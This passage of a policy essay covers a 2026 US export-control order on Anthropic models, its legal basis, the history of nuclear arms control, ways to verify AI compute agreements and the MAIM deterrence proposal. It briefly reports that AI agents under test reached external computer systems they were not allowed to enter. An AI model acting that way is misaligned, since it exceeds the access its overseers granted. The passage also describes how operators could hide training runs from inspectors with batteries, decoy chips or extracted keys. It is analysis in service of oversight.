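Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he did not describe in detail. He said BIS had not sent the letter to other departments for review because it was not required to. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked for the evidence in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and had also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in public use.

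The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him saying that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

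The order therefore changed how a company protected and tested its models, which is a form of steering. It may also influence other companies. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process that President Trump set up in June. The threat of these tools may achieve more than the government's rare use of them, as in Miller's account of nuclear sanctions.

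### Whether access is an export

The government's legal position was weaker than its practical one. Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick applied this country-specific power to foreigners everywhere.

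Someone who uses a model hosted by Anthropic sends a question to the company's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated such remote use of software as a service, not an export. A bill before Congress in 2026 would have given BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

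American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this does not cover ordinary users either, because a chat with a model does not reveal the technology behind it. The best counter-argument is that enough answers can help a rival copy some of the model's abilities, a process called distillation. But the regulations exclude the machine-readable version of a program from this rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation alone would not make every answer an export.

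On 23 June, a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued the government over the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the judges with little to decide. If so, the government will have changed course before the courts reached a final decision on its powers, as it did with *The Progressive* and Bernstein's encryption program.

Whatever the courts decide, the order worked quickly because Anthropic had kept the weights and ran the model on computers it could control. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, users could have downloaded thousands of copies before Lutnick wrote to it on 12 June, and switching off its own service would not have affected those copies. American export rules generally exempt software that its owner has already published. Commerce could try to stop an American company before publication, but it would then face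 the free-speech questions that *Junger* and *Corley* left open. Commerce has no comparable power over a laboratory in Beijing that publishes its own model.

### Measuring how long control lasts

Developers could supply the most useful missing number, the rate at which the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling. Each year they could tell a regulator, in confidence, how much compute they would need to reproduce their best model from the year before. If they usually needed about half the original compute, a limit on chips could hold back a small group for many years. If they needed a sixth or less, governments should plan on having only two or three years to prepare defences. The regulator would need separate figures for training with and without another model's answers, because training on those answers, known as distillation, could make a developer's methods look more efficient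 than they are.

How useful it is to restrict a hosted model depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same dangerous things. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could measure this delay by running the same hacking tests on each new closed and open model and publishing the dates on which they passed. Orders like Lutnick's would be a serious tool if the delay were two years, but if it were three months, they would mostly inconvenience one company's customers.

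The November 2026 rule is a rougher test of whether chips are the scarce input. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days to get a licence. If Chinese developers fall further behind over the next two years, renting chips probably mattered a great deal. If they keep pace, researchers will have to find out how. Better methods or distillation would be strong evidence against treating chips as the scarce input, but Huawei's chips, smuggled chips or chips that Washington decided to sell them would not.

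## Whether rival states can agree and check each other

The United States can restrict China's supply of chips without China's consent. But it would need an agreement to limit what Chinese developers do with the chips they already have, and China would want limits on American developers in return. Each government would then have to check whether the other was complying.

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with nuclear weapons in 1946 and failed to solve it. They did better in the 1960s, partly because they sought more limited agreements.

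### The Baruch Plan

The most detailed American proposal came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Inspectors would then not have to guess why a country was running a uranium mine, because any mine outside the authority's control would break the rules.

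Countries could still do research and run nuclear power stations under licence. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, but would keep making bombs until the authority existed. The consultants also hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" uranium that nobody could use in a weapon, but this later proved impossible.

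President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch opened on 14 June 1946 by offering the delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He had made important changes to the plan. Countries that broke the rules would now face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Private companies could go on mining and refining uranium. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable.

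Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw a problem with the survey: the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. Like Baruch, he asked the other side to take the first risk. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have lost its whole advantage before it had good evidence that the Soviet Union was complying.

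Baruch focused the public argument on the veto and left himself little room to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power was war, and a veto could not prevent war. By December 1946, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. When the UN commission voted that month, ten countries supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it.

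A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Soviet diplomats had already placed atomic energy last on a long agenda for a meeting in Moscow in December 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. American generals wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

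Historians know much less about the Soviet side of these talks than about the American side. But better drafting would not have saved the plan if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that several causes were each enough to make it fail.

### What had changed by 1968

Boudreaux and colleagues, in a RAND study summarised by Hatz, contrast the Baruch Plan with the NPT. Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. By the time of the NPT, each superpower could destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a document in which Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, predicted that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. The superpowers began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965 as tacit partners.

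Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Defining that balance may be harder than it was with nuclear weapons. Extra warheads eventually added little military value, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a better AI model stops being useful.

The NPT is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons. It suggests that the United States and China might agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or smaller states, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would restrain each other.

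### Three inspections or seven

When the superpowers negotiated a mutual ban on nuclear tests, each could detect the other's tests in the air, under water or in space from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and the Soviet Union feared that they would be spies.

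In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough, but Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviets were offering three and the Americans were demanding seven. The two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the wording of the treaty.

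Suppose seismographs record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. The probability that they visit at least one test site is

- with three inspections: 1 − (47 × 46 × 45 × 44 × 43) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 28 per cent
- with seven inspections: 1 − (43 × 42 × 41 × 40 × 39) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 55 per cent

Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Either number might deter a government from cheating, but neither would make cheating impossible. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept.

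The negotiators gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all other tests, which each side could monitor with its own equipment. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but barely slowed the arms race, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

A similar agreement on AI might cover only very large data centres, which satellites can find. It could be negotiated quickly, but developers might respond as the weapons designers did, by moving their work outside the agreement's limits. They could use several smaller sites or put more effort into methods that need less computing power.

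### Proving that a data centre did nothing wrong

Daley considers a modest agreement between the United States and China to prevent surprise. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. A joint office would compare the data centres' records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if they did not match.

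The office would have to confirm declared training runs and also show that no undeclared run had taken place. The second task is harder because it means accounting for what all the other chips were doing. That evidence could be valuable to a rival, since electricity records that rule out a secret training run may also reveal when a company trains its models and how quickly it is expanding. A government that hides those details leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.

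The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. Daley thinks AI could make the conflict worse. Better software for analysing a data centre's records would help inspectors catch cheats, but it would also help them extract secrets, so the host would want to hand over less.

He also points out that verification cannot create a shared interest. Early warning appeals to two countries that both expect to keep developing AI and fear being surprised. If one of them expects a short lead to give it permanent dominance, it has a strong reason to keep its progress secret.

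### The tools

In 2023, Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification for lessons about AI. According to Hatz, he concluded that governments could reduce the problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. The main proposals differ considerably in how close they are to working.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss | Readiness |
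|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and roughly where it is | Smuggled chips and chips from undeclared factories | Possible now, with new laws and manufacturers' help |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Where large data centres are and when they are busy | Disguised sites, and a small secret run inside a large site | Satellites already find large sites; identifying the type of work is experimental |
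| Site inspection | How many chips a building holds and how they are connected | Undeclared sites, and what the chips did before the visit | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods, but no rules exist for data centres |
| Records of training runs | The size of each run and perhaps whether it followed the rules | Work on chips that keep no records | Mostly research |

To check that a registered chip is where its owner says it is, an inspector could send it a coded question and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer takes a hundredth of a second to come back, the chip is at most

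200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the computer that asked. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a decoy. In October 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from Intel and AMD server processors. They could then fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its secure mode. A government that owns thousands of chips could spend far more.

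Power monitoring can help identify training runs because their chips work in step, which tends to make the building's electricity use rise and fall sharply. Answering questions from millions of users produces a smoother pattern, but an operator can disguise the difference with batteries or pointless calculations. A large site can also hide a run. The 29,000-chip run from the previous section's example would draw about 37 megawatts, less than 4 per cent of a one-gigawatt site's power use.

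In 2023, Yonadav Shavit described a way to check a developer's training records. Each chip would periodically store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short number that changes if any weight changes. The developer would keep the training data and copies of the weights from different stages of the run. An inspector would pick a chip, read its fingerprint and ask for the matching weights. The inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training to check that it led to the next saved copy. If the developer had used the chip for something secret, it would have fingerprints that it could not match to its records.

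Inspectors would not have to examine many chips. If a country has *N* chips and uses *c* of them for a secret run, the probability that a random sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − c/N)ˢ

If a country has a million chips and a secret training run uses 29,000 of them, inspectors who sample 100 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from the run. If better training methods cut the run to 1,100 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 2,700 for the same chance, which is still practical.

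The calculation assumes that every chip is on the list and that nobody can alter its memory. Today's chips do not keep such records, so governments would have to wait for new chips or find a way to modify existing ones. Inspectors would also see valuable weights and data unless they did the checking on a system that both the United States and China trusted, and nobody has built one yet.

In 2025 Baker and others proposed combining several checks, including protection for whistle-blowers. If four independent methods each missed half of all secret training runs, together they would miss only about 6 per cent. But the methods are only partly independent. A warehouse of smuggled chips would escape the registry, the inspectors and the record-keeping, leaving satellites, spies and whistle-blowers to find it.

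### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments might restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a version of nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a country would not try to gain control of the world through superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project if it seemed about to succeed.

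The sabotage could start with spies quietly spoiling a training run. If that failed, rivals could launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities and telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack. If they are right that each country could stop the other, the United States and China would share the kind of vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues think made the NPT possible.

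Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, are among those who doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government would have to attack an AI project *before* it succeeded, based on an estimate of how close it was. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a probability *q* of leading to domination, which would cost it *L*, while attacking would cost it *C* in retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

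q × L > C

If the government would lose 100 from being dominated and 20 from retaliation, it attacks once it thinks *q* is above one in five. The rival may believe that its own project is an ordinary commercial model with a *q* of one in a hundred. It would then see no reason to stop, and the attack would surprise it.

Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm put about a thousand Iranian centrifuges out of action in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, so bombing a data centre might delay them by a few months while they found other chips. That delay could still matter a great deal to a country trying to catch up.

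In another paper in Hatz's review, Seth Baum and colleagues propose using deterrence for nearly the opposite purpose. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, MAIM would fail because nobody would dare to sabotage a rival's infrastructure. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing advanced AI faster could make great-power relations more stable.

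MAIM would also make governments less willing to accept verification, because a full list of a country's data centres, though useful to inspectors, would also help an enemy choose targets. Most governments will already be aware of this risk after the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

Unlike Truman, an American president who promised to limit AI training would have to make private companies comply, probably through a new law. AI has also not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached external computer systems they were not supposed to enter, but these incidents did not persuade most politicians that AI is an emergency.

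They did affect the companies. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and stopped training its most capable models again in September. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

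A company is sensible to pause when its own safety tests fail, but rivals cannot easily tell how much work it has stopped. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm the pause, so they may be more useful to an agreement than the pause itself. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September also provides for external auditors, but a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

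At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he said the technology had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay on 22 November that people might not keep control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but neither she nor Wang could commit the United States to anything.

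### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges candid and constructive.

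Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to start a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

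Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him saying they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Sharing tests is easier than sharing models, but a detailed test for dangerous hacking shows which attacks its designers fear.

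Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". Neither government appears to have published results from a separate meeting of the AI dialogue in November.

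A promise to keep weapons under human control is especially hard to check, because a software change that no satellite could detect can let a drone fire without an officer's permission. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. Even a detailed promise would depend mostly on each military's interest in keeping it.

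That interest may be real. The two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to prevent misunderstandings in a crisis. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping says that regular communication can stop accidents at sea from escalating. A warning about an escaped AI agent could also prevent escalation, especially if the agent's attack looked deliberate.

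Chips remain the main obstacle to a more ambitious agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the summit left the dispute over export controls unresolved. China has long described the controls as an attempt to hold back its development, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Beijing could see a plan that began by counting Chinese chips much as Moscow saw Baruch's survey. The United States would learn how many advanced chips China has made or smuggled in, which is one of China's most useful secrets, while still controlling much of the world's supply.

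Russia has shown less interest in limits. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in December 2024 Russia was one of three countries to vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported. More recently, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent's description of the dialogue without criticism. The United States and China could start without Russia, which has far fewer advanced chips than either. But if an agreement left Russia out for long, developers could build data centres there, where electricity is plentiful and the agreement wouldn't apply.

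### A joint experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether they could monitor each other's underground nuclear explosions. American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which the two countries had signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.

The United States and China could run a similar experiment with AI, each letting the other monitor one ordinary data centre for six months. The hosts would secretly carry out forbidden training runs in randomly chosen weeks, and the visitors would try to identify those weeks. Afterwards the visitors would write down everything they had learned about the hosts' technology. If they found nine runs out of ten and learned little else, Daley's conflict between assurance and secrecy would be manageable at known sites.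 If they found only half, or learned enough to describe the hosts' training methods well, a treaty would need better tools.

Finding hidden sites requires a separate test, which the United States could try first with an ally. American analysts would try to list every large data centre in Britain from satellite images, electricity data and sales records, and the British government would tell them how many they had missed. If they missed several in a friendly country that was not trying hard to hide them, they would probably do worse in China.

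None of this would show whether the two governments want an agreement. The incident channel may provide some evidence if either government uses it to report an embarrassing accident before the other finds out. If they use it only to share news already in the press, they are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.
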